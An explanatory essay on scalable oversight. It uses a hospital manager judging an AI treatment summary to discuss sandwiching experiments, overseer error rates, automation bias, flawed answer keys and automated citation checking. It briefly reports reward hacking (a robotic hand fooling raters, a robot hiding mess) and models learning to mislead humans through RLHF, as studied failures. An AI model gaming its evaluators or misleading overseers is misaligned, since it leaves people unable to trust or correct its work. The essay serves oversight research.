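# Overseeing AI answers in expert fields when the overseer cannot easily check them

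## The problem of judging answers one cannot check

Scalable oversight is a field of AI safety research on how people can supervise AI systems whose work they cannot easily check. This problem is already common. Language models answer questions in medicine, law, mathematics and science, and an *overseer*, who may be a person or another AI system, has to decide whether to act on the answers. An *expert* is a person who could judge the answer correctly, given enough time. Often the overseer is not an expert, and experts are few and busy.

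### A treatment summary with thirty citations

Suppose the manager of a hospital's orthopaedic department asks a model whether the department should change the blood thinner it gives after hip replacements. The model returns a four-page summary that recommends the change and cites thirty studies.

The manager has no medical training, but she can look up each reference and confirm that the paper exists, that the named authors wrote it, and that a quoted sentence appears in it. These checks catch real failures. Fortune (2025) described a 526-page report on the health workforce that the consulting firm Deloitte wrote for the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador. The report cited academic papers that do not exist and credited real researchers with work they had not done. The manager needs to look up each reference because invented ones can "look perfectly real", as Maxim Topaz of Columbia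 University's School of Nursing warns in CBS News' *AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find*. An AI tool put one into a paper of his own, and it got through several layers of peer review before an editor noticed.

However, checking citations does not show whether the recommendation is right. According to Global News' *Deloitte report for Newfoundland government found to have apparently false citations*, Deloitte acknowledged the wrong citations but stood by its staffing plan. Deloitte had an obvious interest in defending the plan, but a plan can be sound even if a footnote is false. A summary with thirty genuine references can also recommend the wrong drug.

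Judging the recommendation itself requires a specialist. A haematologist would ask whether the trials enrolled patients like the department's, whether the investigators gave the older drug at its proper dose, and whether they counted clots and deaths or only measured a laboratory value. She might also remember a large trial that the summary leaves out. The manager could read the same thirty papers without noticing any of these things.

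Even the haematologist cannot tell in an afternoon whether the thirty studies fairly represent everything known on the subject. Medicine's procedure for this is the systematic review, in which a team searches for all the relevant studies and appraises them by explicit rules. *Web-Based Software Tools for Systematic Literature Review in Medicine* cites an average of 67.3 weeks per review and a labour cost of more than US$141,000. It also cites an analysis of the lung cancer literature in which up-to-date reviews covered only 10% to 17% of the primary evidence, so the manager cannot count on finding a finished review to compare against. *A decade of systematic reviews* records that reviews at one American medical centre took an average of 295 days to reach submission and 642 days to reach publication. A model might work much faster than these human teams, but someone would then have to judge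 its review.

### Three reasons why verification is hard

The manager's first obstacle is **missing knowledge**. Another week with the summary would help her little, because she does not know what to ask about it. She needs training, or a method that turns the haematologist's question into one she can answer, such as whether a given trial admitted patients over eighty. Even then, she may make mistakes in the check. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) gives guarantees that depend separately on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the human performs the check incorrectly.

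Even an overseer who knows exactly how to check an answer may not have **the time to do it**. The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives the example of adding two 900-digit numbers. Anyone who can add can check the sum, but checking takes as much work as the addition did. Mathematicians now face a similar problem with research papers. "Verification has become the expensive step", according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), because models can generate papers much faster than referees can read them. Some checks also require a long wait. Wei points out that anyone can propose a new diet in one sentence, but finding out whether it benefits people in general would take years.

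The remaining reason is that some questions have **no agreed correct answer**. Two haematologists who have read every trial may still disagree about how many extra bleeds the department should accept to prevent one clot, and two lawyers may disagree about a point that no court has decided. More knowledge or time may not resolve these disagreements. Wei lists agreement on what a good solution looks like first among the properties that make a task verifiable. Without that agreement, an overseer's verdict is not right or wrong in the ordinary sense. One can only measure how often the overseer's verdicts match those of a panel, and the choice of panel partly determines the result.

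Most writing on the subject concerns the other two difficulties. *AI Alignment* (2023), a broad survey, traces the problem to the high cost of frequent human evaluation and the complexity of what people must evaluate. Both difficulties presuppose that a correct verdict exists but is hard to reach.

### Why ordinary human feedback fails

Developers have long supervised language models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides it into three steps. First, people rate or compare a model's outputs. Then a second model, the reward model, learns to predict these judgments. Finally, developers train the first model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

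Human ratings are adequate for training a model to write a polite email, because the rater can see whether the email is polite. A rater with the manager's knowledge cannot easily check the medicine in the treatment summary, and will tend to approve of a confident tone, a clear layout and a long reference list. The reward model learns what raters approve of, so training strengthens those features whether or not the medicine is right.

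Casper and colleagues retell a robotics case that shows the mechanism in a task requiring no expert knowledge. Researchers trained a robotic hand to grasp an object in a three-dimensional simulation, using feedback from people who saw only flat images. The hand learned to move into the raters' line of sight rather than towards the object, because the raters could not tell the difference. This is *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high score from its judge without doing the task better. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) examines the equivalent in language models, which is learning to persuade people of wrong answers.

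Better-paid and more careful raters would solve only part of the problem, according to Casper and colleagues. They class haste, inattention and a partial view of the situation as tractable faults, which better practice within RLHF could address. They class two other problems as fundamental, meaning that a full remedy would require something other than RLHF: people judge difficult tasks badly even with full information and plenty of time, and people can be misled. They acknowledge that the line between tractable and fundamental is not sharp, but the manager's trouble with the haematology is clearly fundamental.

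Overseers' own biases make the problem worse. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) single out two. *Automation bias* is the tendency to assume that a machine's solution is correct and to pay too little attention to contrary information. *Confirmation bias* is the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. Recchia and colleagues expect undue deference to become more likely when evaluators think the system knows more than they do. In an expert field, evaluators will often be right to think so, which makes it hard to persuade them not to defer.

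### Scalable oversight and sandwiching

The term *scalable oversight* goes back to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), where the main problem was the time oversight takes. The example is a robot that cleans an office. Ideally, its reward would reflect how happy the user would be after inspecting the result for a few hours. Nobody can spend hours inspecting every training run, so the designers rely on signals that are quicker to check, such as whether the user seems happy on seeing the office. A robot can satisfy those signals by hiding the mess under the rug.

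Later authors focused on the gap in ability between overseer and model. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, define the problem as supervising systems that may outperform us on most of the skills a task requires. Scalable oversight now means methods that let a weaker overseer reliably supervise a stronger model, usually with AI help. Much of the research aims to produce training signals, but the hospital manager needs only a verdict on one answer from one model. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* notes that overseers of deployed models are often in her position.

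It is hard to know whether such a method works when the people using it cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed an experimental design for testing this, called *sandwiching*, which Bowman and colleagues developed further. The experimenter picks a task on which a model is more capable than non-experts but less capable than experts. The non-experts then use the method being tested to try to get reliable answers from the model, without consulting the experts or anything the experts have written. The experts score the result only after the non-experts are satisfied with it.

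Bowman and colleagues illustrate this by asking whether non-clinicians can get a model to give only appropriate medical advice without consulting clinicians or the medical literature. This ban, which a real hospital would have no reason to impose, imitates a situation in which no doctor knows enough. Doctors are still available to say afterwards what went wrong. If the participants draw on expert knowledge before then, through a textbook or expert-written training examples, the experiment no longer tests the method.

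A *model judge* is a language model that grades or accepts another model's answers. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that careful human oversight will be too expensive to apply to every action of a very powerful model, and that developers can delegate much of it to cheaper AI judges. It concedes that these judges will be less accurate than the expensive oversight and typically weaker than the model they oversee. Somebody therefore has to test the judges' verdicts too.

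Any such test needs *ground truth*, the correct verdict on an answer, known independently of the overseer under test. Experts can supply it when they have the time. Bowman and colleagues also allow experimenters to relax the full design by using an existing set of questions with an answer key. This saves the experts' time, but the experimenter can't see how well the model could have done under careful expert supervision. The manager's question has no answer key, so she has to rely on how her method performed on other questions that had one.

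### Two ways of being wrong

An overseer who must accept or reject an answer can make two different mistakes, and a single score hides which one is happening.

| | The answer is correct | The answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Overseer accepts** | Correct answer kept | Wrong answer let through |
| **Overseer rejects** | Correct answer lost: its share of this column is the **false-rejection rate** (FNR) | Wrong answer caught: its share of this column is the **wrong-answer rejection rate** (TNR) |

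The abbreviations stand for *false negative rate* and *true negative rate*, with correct answers treated as the positive class. A good overseer has a high wrong-answer rejection rate and a low false-rejection rate. Computing either rate requires ground truth, because an answer's column depends on whether the answer is correct.

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is misleading when either correct or incorrect answers are rare. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, make this point about scientific discovery, where most candidate solutions fail. Suppose a model produces 1,000 attempted proofs and 20 are correct. An overseer who rejects every proof is right 980 times, an accuracy of 98%, but has rejected all 20 correct proofs. A second overseer catches 90% of the wrong proofs and wrongly rejects only 5% of the correct ones. Her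 accuracy is lower, about 90%, even though she keeps 19 of the 20 correct proofs.

What she saves is expert time, and Nie and colleagues give a formula for it. Let *p* be the share of answers that are correct. The overseer passes on a fraction *p*(1 − FNR) of all answers that are correct and a fraction (1 − *p*)(1 − TNR) that are wrong. Dividing everything she passes on by the correct part gives

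reviews per correct answer kept = 1 + (1 − *p*)(1 − TNR) / (*p*(1 − FNR)).

In the example, the experts receive 117 proofs, of which 19 are correct, so they review about 6.2 proofs for each correct one. Without a filter, they would review 50. If the overseer caught 95% of the wrong proofs instead of 90%, they would review about 3.6. When correct answers are rare, catching a few more percentage points of the wrong ones therefore saves experts a lot of work. Skipping the expert review would be risky, because only about one in six of the proofs accepted by the 90% filter is correct.

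The manager probably faces the opposite mixture. If her model is right 95 times in 100, she can reach 95% accuracy by accepting whatever it writes, even though her wrong-answer rejection rate would be zero. High accuracy therefore doesn't show that her oversight catches any errors.

Nie and colleagues propose setting a low limit on how often correct answers are rejected, then rejecting as many wrong answers as possible within that limit. This suits discovery, where rejecting a correct proof may mean losing the result. A hospital might reasonably do the reverse and first limit how often wrong answers are accepted, because a wrong answer may reach a patient, while rejecting a correct one may only require a second look.

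### The hope that checking is easier than producing

Almost all methods of scalable oversight depend on the assumption that judging an answer takes less skill or effort than producing it. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) explicitly state that this assumption holds "for many tasks", and add that their research programme is not guaranteed to succeed. The assumption needs testing for each kind of question and each kind of overseer.

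A sudoku puzzle can take an hour to solve and a minute to check. Wei also gives examples where checking is harder, such as an essay that takes longer to fact-check than to write. In a more extreme example from computer science, writing a program that eventually stops is trivial, but no general procedure can decide, for every program, whether it stops. Familiar examples may mislead us about how easy checking is, because people tend to set and delegate tasks whose results they can check.

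Leike and colleagues make an exception for yes-or-no questions. "Yes, change the drug" gives the manager nothing to inspect, so checking it means working out the answer from scratch. They argue that the assumption holds again once the user also asks for an explanation, since evaluating an explanation is typically easier than producing one. That is plausible for a proof that the reader can follow line by line, but much less clear for the treatment summary, because the manager is badly placed to detect a fluent but mistaken explanation.

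It may be more realistic to hope only that people can confirm an error once it has been pointed out. The talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* gives the example of a large codebase, where finding a subtle bug is hard but checking a suspected one is much easier. Nie and colleagues build on the same idea, that finding an error means searching the whole solution while confirming one means looking at a single place. If a second model flagged that the summary omits a certain large trial, the manager could look the trial up, though she might still need the haematologist to say how much the omission matters. If the second model flagged nothing, she would learn much less, because the summary might have no serious fault or the search might have missed it.

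People can also make a task easier to check by doing some of the work in advance. Wei observes that an answer key lets people check a solution to a competition problem in moments, and a thorough set of tests does much the same for code. Someone with the necessary knowledge has to prepare the key or the tests first, so this is most useful when many answers will be checked the same way.

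## Testing the overseer before relying on its verdicts

Before the hospital manager relies on her verdict about the treatment summary, she can test her method on questions with known answers. This takes some expert time at the start, but gives her direct evidence of how often she will be wrong.

### How to run the test

The manager first collects questions that resemble her real ones and have trusted answers. She might use a hundred yes-or-no questions about blood thinners that the hospital's haematologists settled in past years. Unpublished questions are better, because a model will look more reliable on questions that were in its training data than on new ones. A colleague keeps the answers hidden. The model answers every question, and the manager uses her method to decide whether to accept each answer and records her verdict. The colleague scores the verdicts only after she has finished.

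The overseer's score means little until she compares it with what she could have achieved with less effort on the same questions. She needs to know her own accuracy without the model, the model's accuracy without her, and the accuracy of *deference*, which means accepting whatever answer the model gives. The last two are the same if she judges exactly the answers that the model gave on its own. They can differ if she questions the model, because a better prompt may improve the answer before she judges it. The model's solo run should use the best prompt available, so that she isn't credited with the effect of a better prompt.

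Suppose the model is right on 75 of the 100 questions, and the manager's verdicts come out like this:

| | Model correct (75) | Model wrong (25) |
|---|---|---|
| **She accepts** | 63 | 15 |
| **She rejects** | 12 | 10 |

On a yes-or-no question, rejecting one answer means choosing the other, so she ends with 63 + 10 = 73 right answers. If she had accepted every answer, she would have had 75.

Her wrong-answer rejection rate (TNR) is 40% and her false-rejection rate (FNR) is 16%, so she can tell wrong answers from right ones to some degree. She still loses to deference because the model gives three right answers for every wrong one. If *p* is the share of the model's answers that are correct, she beats deference only when

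(1 − *p*) × TNR > *p* × FNR.

To pass the test, the manager's rate of rejecting wrong answers must be more than three times her rate of rejecting right ones if the model is right 75% of the time, and more than nineteen times if it is right 95% of the time. With the 95% model, the same manager with the same two rates would score about 82 against the model's 95. An overseer who passes the test with this year's model may therefore fail it with next year's, even if her judgment hasn't got worse.

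Her verdicts can still be useful even though they score below deference. If she sends the 22 rejected answers to a haematologist instead of overturning them herself, the haematologist will find 10 errors, whereas 22 answers picked at random would contain five or six. After the haematologist corrects them, 85 of the 100 answers would be right. The test should therefore score her verdicts according to how the hospital will use them.

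A hundred questions are too few to establish a difference of two points. The manager disagreed with the model 22 times and was right 10 times, which could easily happen by chance. Her 40% comes from only 25 wrong answers, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 60%. She could measure it more precisely by adding questions the model tends to get wrong, then using the model's usual accuracy in the formula.

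### An encouraging early result

Bowman and colleagues ran an influential test of this kind in 2022. They recruited ten people through a data-labelling firm and let them chat with a language model while answering multiple-choice questions. Five people worked on MMLU, a collection of exam questions from high-school to professional level. The other five worked on QuALITY, which asks about stories of roughly 5,000 words, and had five minutes per question, which was not enough time to read the story. Each person answered 100 questions with the model and a different 100 without it. No one could search the web.

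| Accuracy (%) | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model alone, asked plainly | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Model alone, best prompting | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| Person with model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Published estimate for experts | 90.0 | 93.5 |

People working with the model beat the best version of the model alone by about ten percentage points on both tasks. Some said it helped to ask for individual facts before the answer, or to wipe the conversation and ask again to see whether the model contradicted itself. On the stories, they also found it useful to ask for a quotation and then look for it in the text.

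Bowman and colleagues gave several reasons for caution. They excluded one participant from each task because these two scored 84% and 89% unaided, better than the model, and so were not weaker overseers. Excluding them also made it harder to observe cases where the model's help was useless. Participants saw the correct answer after each question and could learn which tactics worked, an advantage that real overseers lack. This may not have mattered much, since accuracy improved by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves of the work. Overconfidence was a larger problem. When the pooled vote of the MMLU participants reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right only 81% of the time.

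### Did the participants judge the model or just add their own knowledge?

Recchia and colleagues later obtained the transcripts, along with those of a replication that used a stronger model. On MMLU, conversations that ended in a right answer were shorter, with an average of 4.5 messages from the participant, against 5.6 for those that ended in a wrong one. In the replication, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. One might expect the opposite pattern if cross-examination had exposed the model's errors. Recchia and colleagues report that accuracy was highest when the participant sent no messages, and they suggest that participants answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest.

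Some invented figures show how effective it can be to defer to the model only on questions one can't answer. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40 of 100 four-option questions and guesses the other 60, for a score of about 55. The model gets 60 right and is equally accurate on the questions she knows and the ones she doesn't. If she answers her 40 and defers on the rest, the pair scores 40 + 36 = 76. These figures are close to the MMLU results, even though she has not assessed any of the model's answers. With a model that is right 95% of the time, she would add only two points. She would add nothing if the model got all 40 of her questions right.

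The reanalysis is suggestive but not conclusive. People probably send more messages about hard questions and also get more of them wrong, which would produce the same pattern even if cross-examination helped. The explanation also doesn't fit QuALITY, where conversation length had no relation to accuracy. Participants there could not have known the answers beforehand, but they could check the model's claims against the story in front of them. The QuALITY result is therefore better evidence of real oversight than the MMLU result.

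### Two experiments in unfamiliar fields

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments in fields where participants would know very little: contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Every question had two possible answers. The researchers chose questions so that the model was right on three-quarters of them, so a participant who always deferred to the model would score 75%.

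In the first experiment, 192 people recruited online each discussed four questions with GPT-3.5, spending about seven minutes on each. The instructions included the tactics that Bowman's participants had found useful. Participants scored 55% before talking to the model and 71% afterwards, significantly below the 75% they would have scored by deferring to it. The model had initially got exactly one of each person's four questions wrong, and Recchia and colleagues counted 72 people who answered that question correctly. Together with the overall score, this count implies that participants corrected about 38% of the wrong answers and overturned about 18% of the right ones, very close to the manager's hypothetical rates. In 20 of the 72 cases, GPT-3.5 itself argued for the right answer during the conversation, so the participant may have done little to correct it.

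As a simple form of debate, half of the participants also read model-written arguments for both answers before the conversation. These participants scored 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but the planned analysis found no significant benefit. An exploratory analysis found that they were more accurate on the questions the model had got wrong.

In the second experiment, overseers had more time and better tools. The researchers hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, participants estimated how likely each answer was to be correct, then read GPT-4's answer and reasoning and revised their estimates. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without AI tools and gave a final estimate. Half of them also received a list of points to investigate, which GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer.

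The list didn't help. Participants who received it scored 73% and the others 74%, with no significant difference, and again neither group beat deference. Another ten people researched the questions without seeing any AI answer and also averaged 73%. That group was small and not randomly assigned, but its members' scores ranged from 50% to 90%, and the top two outscored all 106 participants in the main experiment.

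Research also made participants more confident in GPT-4's answers, even when those answers were wrong. This happened in the second wave of the experiment too, when participants earned an extra $15 for each correct answer. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research had some value. One participant accepted a wrong answer after finding "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". Such failures were partly due to the points GPT-4 suggested. Experts who looked at the twelve questions it got wrong judged that only 39% of its suggested points were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

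These experiments tested simple methods with models from 2023, and Recchia and colleagues do not claim that better methods will fail. But their results are consistent with a review they cite of 106 experiments, in which teams of people and AI systems did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. When the AI was better, adding a person usually lowered performance.

### How bias enters the verdict

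Automation bias can affect an overseer as soon as she sees the model's answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how users of older automated systems, in settings such as aviation, overlooked problems that the systems failed to flag and followed their advice when it was wrong. The report also cites evidence of the bias in AI-assisted medical diagnosis. The bias's strength appears to depend on the task, the interface design and whether users are accountable for the result.

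Confirmation bias can then affect how she checks the answer. Wrong answers often contain many true statements. If the treatment summary recommends the wrong drug but describes the old one accurately, the manager may trust the summary more with each description she confirms, even though none of these descriptions shows which drug is better. Recchia and colleagues suspect that participants in their second experiment similarly gained confidence whenever they found support for any of GPT-4's claims.

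A search that finds nothing wrong can justify somewhat more confidence in an answer. How much more depends on how likely the search was to expose an error. Suppose the manager is 75% confident at first, would discover a wrong answer only 20% of the time, and never wrongly objects to a correct one. After an unsuccessful search, she should be 0.75 / (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.8), or about 79%, confident. If she would discover 80% of wrong answers, the same calculation gives 94%. People who can't tell a weak search from a strong one will tend to become too confident after a weak one. The test gives the manager an estimate of how strong her searches are.

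A common remedy for overreliance is to have people commit to an answer before they see the model's. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) cites an experiment in which this reduced overreliance, although people preferred designs that did not require it. It may work less well when the overseer knows almost nothing about the subject. Participants in Recchia's second experiment estimated the probabilities before seeing GPT-4's answer, and still became more confident in its errors. They may have trusted a detailed explanation over their own first estimates because those estimates were close to guesses.

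The tester can look for both biases by recording the manager's confidence before she sees each answer, after she reads it and after she checks it. The tester should then separate the questions the model got right from those it got wrong. If checking raises her confidence equally in both groups, it is not helping her tell right answers from wrong ones. This also matters to the hospital, because *READY or Not* (2026) points out that mandatory human review can give false assurance when the reviewers cannot do the checking.

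### Test material with the errors marked

A test that scores only acceptance and rejection can't show whether an overseer found the fault in an answer. An overseer might reject a bad summary because she dislikes its tone. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) makes a stricter test possible. It contains correct and flawed long answers in medicine, mathematics, science, programming, law and Lojban, and for most of the flawed ones it records where the error is or what is wrong.

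The source of the errors differs by field. The medical answers contain mistakes that GPT-4 made on its own when answering exam questions. For mathematics, the researchers had a model insert errors into sound solutions and checked the results by hand. For science, experts, most of them with doctorates, revised misleading solutions so that a non-expert with internet access might still believe them. In law, surgery and Lojban, reviewers judged model-written arguments sentence by sentence, and a sentence counted as flawed only if at least two reviewers objected.

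In an updated version, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) asked models both to say whether an answer was flawed and to identify the flaw. These turned out to be different abilities, since on the science questions GPT-4o recognised flawed solutions about as well as Claude Opus 4 but was worse at naming the error. The hardest cases were arguments that reached the right verdict on a piece of code for the wrong reasons. The best model identified the fault in 40% of these and human programmers in 26%, though the experts often disagreed about what the fault was.

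The best model identified the error in the medical answers 80% of the time, compared with 34% for a single clinician. A language model decided whether each description of an error matched the expert's, which may have favoured some styles of explanation. Even so, Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that the best models they tested matched or exceeded estimated expert performance on most of the collections. *FindTheFlaws* is therefore more useful for testing people and weaker models than for finding the limits of the strongest ones.

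The medical work also suggested that overseers' instructions matter. For the last 170 of the 319 questions, the researchers warned the clinicians that the model did badly on the set. The clinician who had judged all the questions then agreed with the model 58% of the time, down from 69%, and with the official answers 58% of the time, up from 46%. The other clinicians showed no significant change, and the later questions may have differed from the earlier ones. It would still be sensible to tell overseers the same thing about the model's reliability in a test as in real use.

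### When the answer key is wrong

The official answers may also be wrong. Clinicians working on the *FindTheFlaws* medical questions agreed with the exam's answer key only 51% to 59% of the time, after a median of 29 minutes per question. On 97 of the 319 questions, neither clinician chose the official answer, and the researchers excluded these from their results. They could not tell whether the clinicians or the key had erred, or whether British and American practice differed. They may have made the problem worse by choosing many questions that GPT-4 had answered wrongly according to the key, since this also selects questions where GPT-4 was right and the key was wrong.

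*HLE-Verified* (2026) classifies similar faults in Humanity's Last Exam, a widely used set of very difficult questions. A question may leave out a condition needed to answer it, in which case no verdict on the answer is correct. If the official answer is wrong, the test marks correct verdicts as wrong. Errors in the accompanying solution matter mainly when the overseer has to explain what is wrong with an answer.

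Expert vetting does not reliably prevent such faults. FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) describes a corrected version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. The reference site systems-analysis.ru reports 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones out of an original 350.

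Even a few errors in the answer key can distort a test that uses a strong model's answers. Suppose a model is right on 95% of yes-or-no questions and the key is wrong on 5%, independently of the model. The model and the key will then disagree on 9.5% of the questions, and the key will be wrong in half of these cases. A perfect overseer would reject only the half in which the model is wrong, so her measured wrong-answer rejection rate would be 50%.

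An expert should therefore re-examine the questions on which the overseer and the key disagree, as well as a sample of those on which they agree. Reviewing only the disagreements would correct errors in the key that lowered the overseer's score but miss those that raised it.

### Signs that the test was too easy

A good score is weaker evidence that the method helps if the overseer would have done nearly as well without it, which is why Bowman and colleagues left out their two strongest participants. The score is also suspect if she could have looked up the answers. Recchia and colleagues reworded their law and surgery questions so that a search for the exact text would not find the answer, and *FindTheFlaws* left out medical questions whose answers appeared on the first page of Google results.

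The wrong answers may also have been too obviously wrong. Errors that researchers plant may differ from the ones a model makes, or would make if it were trying to deceive. Faulty reasoning also seems easier to spot when it leads to a wrong conclusion, so a test with only wrong conclusions would be little evidence of whether the manager could notice a bad justification for a sound recommendation.

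Finally, the tester should check whether the manager's performance falls as the questions get harder. Her colleague could sort the hundred questions by how long the haematologists took to settle them, then compare how often she rejected wrong answers on the quickest and slowest questions. If she missed more errors on the slower ones, she should expect to miss even more in the treatment summary, which is harder to judge than any of the questions because it combines the results of thirty studies.

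## Checking an answer's claims against sources

The treatment summary is harder to judge than any question in the manager's test, but she can compare its claims with the thirty studies it cites. An *evidence check* automates this comparison by using a program, usually a language model with suitable instructions, to test whether a source supports a particular claim. The result is less certain than running code or checking a formal proof, but the method works on ordinary prose, which makes up most medical and legal answers.

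### How an evidence check works

Suppose the summary says of the new drug, "It halved the rate of clots without increasing major bleeding," and gives one reference.

The checker first splits the sentence into two claims, one about clots and one about bleeding, because the trial may support only one of them. Splitting can change the meaning if it drops a condition. If the sentence had begun "In patients under 65", both claims would need to include that phrase.

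The checker then makes each claim self-contained. Nobody can test "It halved the rate of clots" without knowing which drug, which patients and which comparison. The checker could rewrite it as "After hip replacement, drug B halved the rate of clots compared with drug A." If the checker guesses any of these details wrongly, it will test a claim that isn't in the summary.

Next, the checker needs a source. It can fetch the document the answer cites, which tests the citation, or search for any document relevant to the claim, which comes closer to testing the claim itself. Even matching claims to their citations can be difficult. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) warns its human annotators that a sentence's citation may appear in an earlier paragraph, and that the separate AI research agents contributing to one report may each number their sources differently. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026)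 argues that logs of what an AI system did often don't record which source supports which claim.

When the source is long, the usual approach is to divide it into short passages and retrieve the ones closest in meaning to the claim. Many systems also write their answers from passages retrieved this way. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* points out that such answers can still contain false statements, so they need checking too.

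The checker reads the passages and labels the claim as supported, contradicted or not found. "Not found" is the hardest label to interpret because the model may have invented the claim, the page may be behind a paywall, or the figure may be in a table that the checker failed to read.

Finally, someone has to combine the labels. The share of supported claims is a convenient score for comparing models. A hospital might instead require support for every claim, or give claims about doses more weight than claims about publication years.

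OpenAI's WebGPT (2021) searched the web and collected quotations so that human raters could judge its answers more easily, and DeepMind's GopherCite (2022) supported its answers with verbatim quotations. FActScore (2023) automated more of the judging by splitting model-written biographies into single facts and computing the share that Wikipedia supported. Google DeepMind's SAFE (2024) also rewrote each fact to stand alone, then checked it with Google searches.

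### Sources that do not exist

*When fluency outpaces provenance* separates three questions about a citation: whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the reader's purpose. A source can exist without supporting the claim or being adequate for that purpose.

The easiest thing to check about a cited source is whether it exists. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested the web addresses that ten AI systems cited in answers to research questions. Between 5% and 18% of the addresses did not load. Between 3% and 13% had probably never existed, since they did not load and the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, held no copy. The test would also count a real page as invented if the archive had missed it, so it is more reliable for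 comparing systems than for judging a single reference.

Two of the systems were *deep-research agents*, which search in many steps and then write a long report with citations. Together they invented 10.7% of their addresses, compared with 4.8% for models that made a single search. Google's agent invented 13.3% and accounted for most of the difference. OpenAI's agent invented 3.5%, a lower rate than six of the eight simpler systems.

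Rao and colleagues ran a second test on questions written by experts, and medicine was among the worst fields. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, 17.4% of the medical links did not load, compared with 4.0% of those in mathematics. Citation reliability also varies with the type of source. In *Multidimensional evaluation of large language models on the AAP in-service examination*, about 62% of the journal articles that GPT-5.0 cited under one setting passed every check, but only 36% of the books did.

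Models can correct most of these failures themselves if they have a tool for checking links. Rao and colleagues gave three models a short program that tests each link and looks for it in the archive. The share of links confirmed as broken fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The program could not classify another 10% to 20% of the links, often because of paywalls or sites that block automated visitors. A much smaller model, GPT-5 nano, used the program but kept proposing links that had already failed the check.

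A citation that passes this check can still be useless. *BizSage* (2026), a paper by the developers of the research system of the same name, audited citations from that system and its competitors. One competitor produced only five invented citations, but about 40% of its genuine ones came from unrelated fields.

### Real sources that do not support the claim

*An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes SourceCheckup, the best-known medical audit. The system writes questions like those people ask on medical forums, collects a model's answers and sources, splits each answer into statements, and checks each statement against those sources. Wu's team tested seven models on 800 questions, which produced 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, 50% to 90% of answers were not fully supported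 by their sources, and some sources contradicted the answers that cited them. Even for GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements were unsupported.

SourceCheckup uses a language model to compare statements with sources, so its results depend on that model's accuracy. Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors*, an account of an earlier version, reports that the model agreed with the doctors' consensus more often than the doctors agreed with one another. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the model was better than a doctor. Two doctors who are each right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and err independently, will agree with each other only 82% of the time, even though each will agree with a perfect consensus 90% of the time. A fairer test would compare the model and each doctor with the consensus of the other doctors.

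Newer models have much better links but still often misstate what the linked pages contain. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, had 14 models write cited reports on 130 research questions. Their software paired each sentence with its citation and fetched the page. A language model then judged whether the page was on the right topic and whether it supported the facts in the sentence. The results for five of the models were:

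| Model | Link works (%) | Page is on topic (%) | Page supports the facts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7 | 95.7 | 76.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3 | 92.3 | 58.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1 | 80.7 | 48.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 93.7 | 47.7 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3 | 87.4 | 38.9 |

More than half of GPT-5.4's citations would not support the claims they are attached to. If the manager clicked on a few, she would probably be reassured, because the links work and lead to relevant pages.

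More searching seemed to make citations less accurate. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of GPT-5.4's citations that passed the factual check fell from 79% to 17%. For Claude Opus 4.6, it fell from 80% to 58%. The researchers suspect that the models confuse facts when combining too many pages. Their software may also have contributed to the drop, because it treats each citation as covering all the uncited sentences before it in the same passage. If reports based on more searching contain longer uncited stretches, more sentences will be tested against a page that was cited for a different claim.

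Not all of these failures mean that the claim was false. Onweller's judge gave a score of zero whether the page contradicted the facts, omitted them or left the judge uncertain. A model can also state something true and cite the wrong source. The Decoder's *AI models often give the right answers* describes a test called CiteVQA, which gives no credit for a right answer if the model points to the wrong place in the document. This rule is sensible in medicine, because a reader who can't trace a claim can't tell a true one from a lucky guess.

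### Sources that are themselves wrong

A trial may have given patients too low a dose of the older blood thinner, which would make the new one look better than it is. If the summary reports the trial's figures accurately, a checker will correctly label the claim as supported, but the manager will still be misled.

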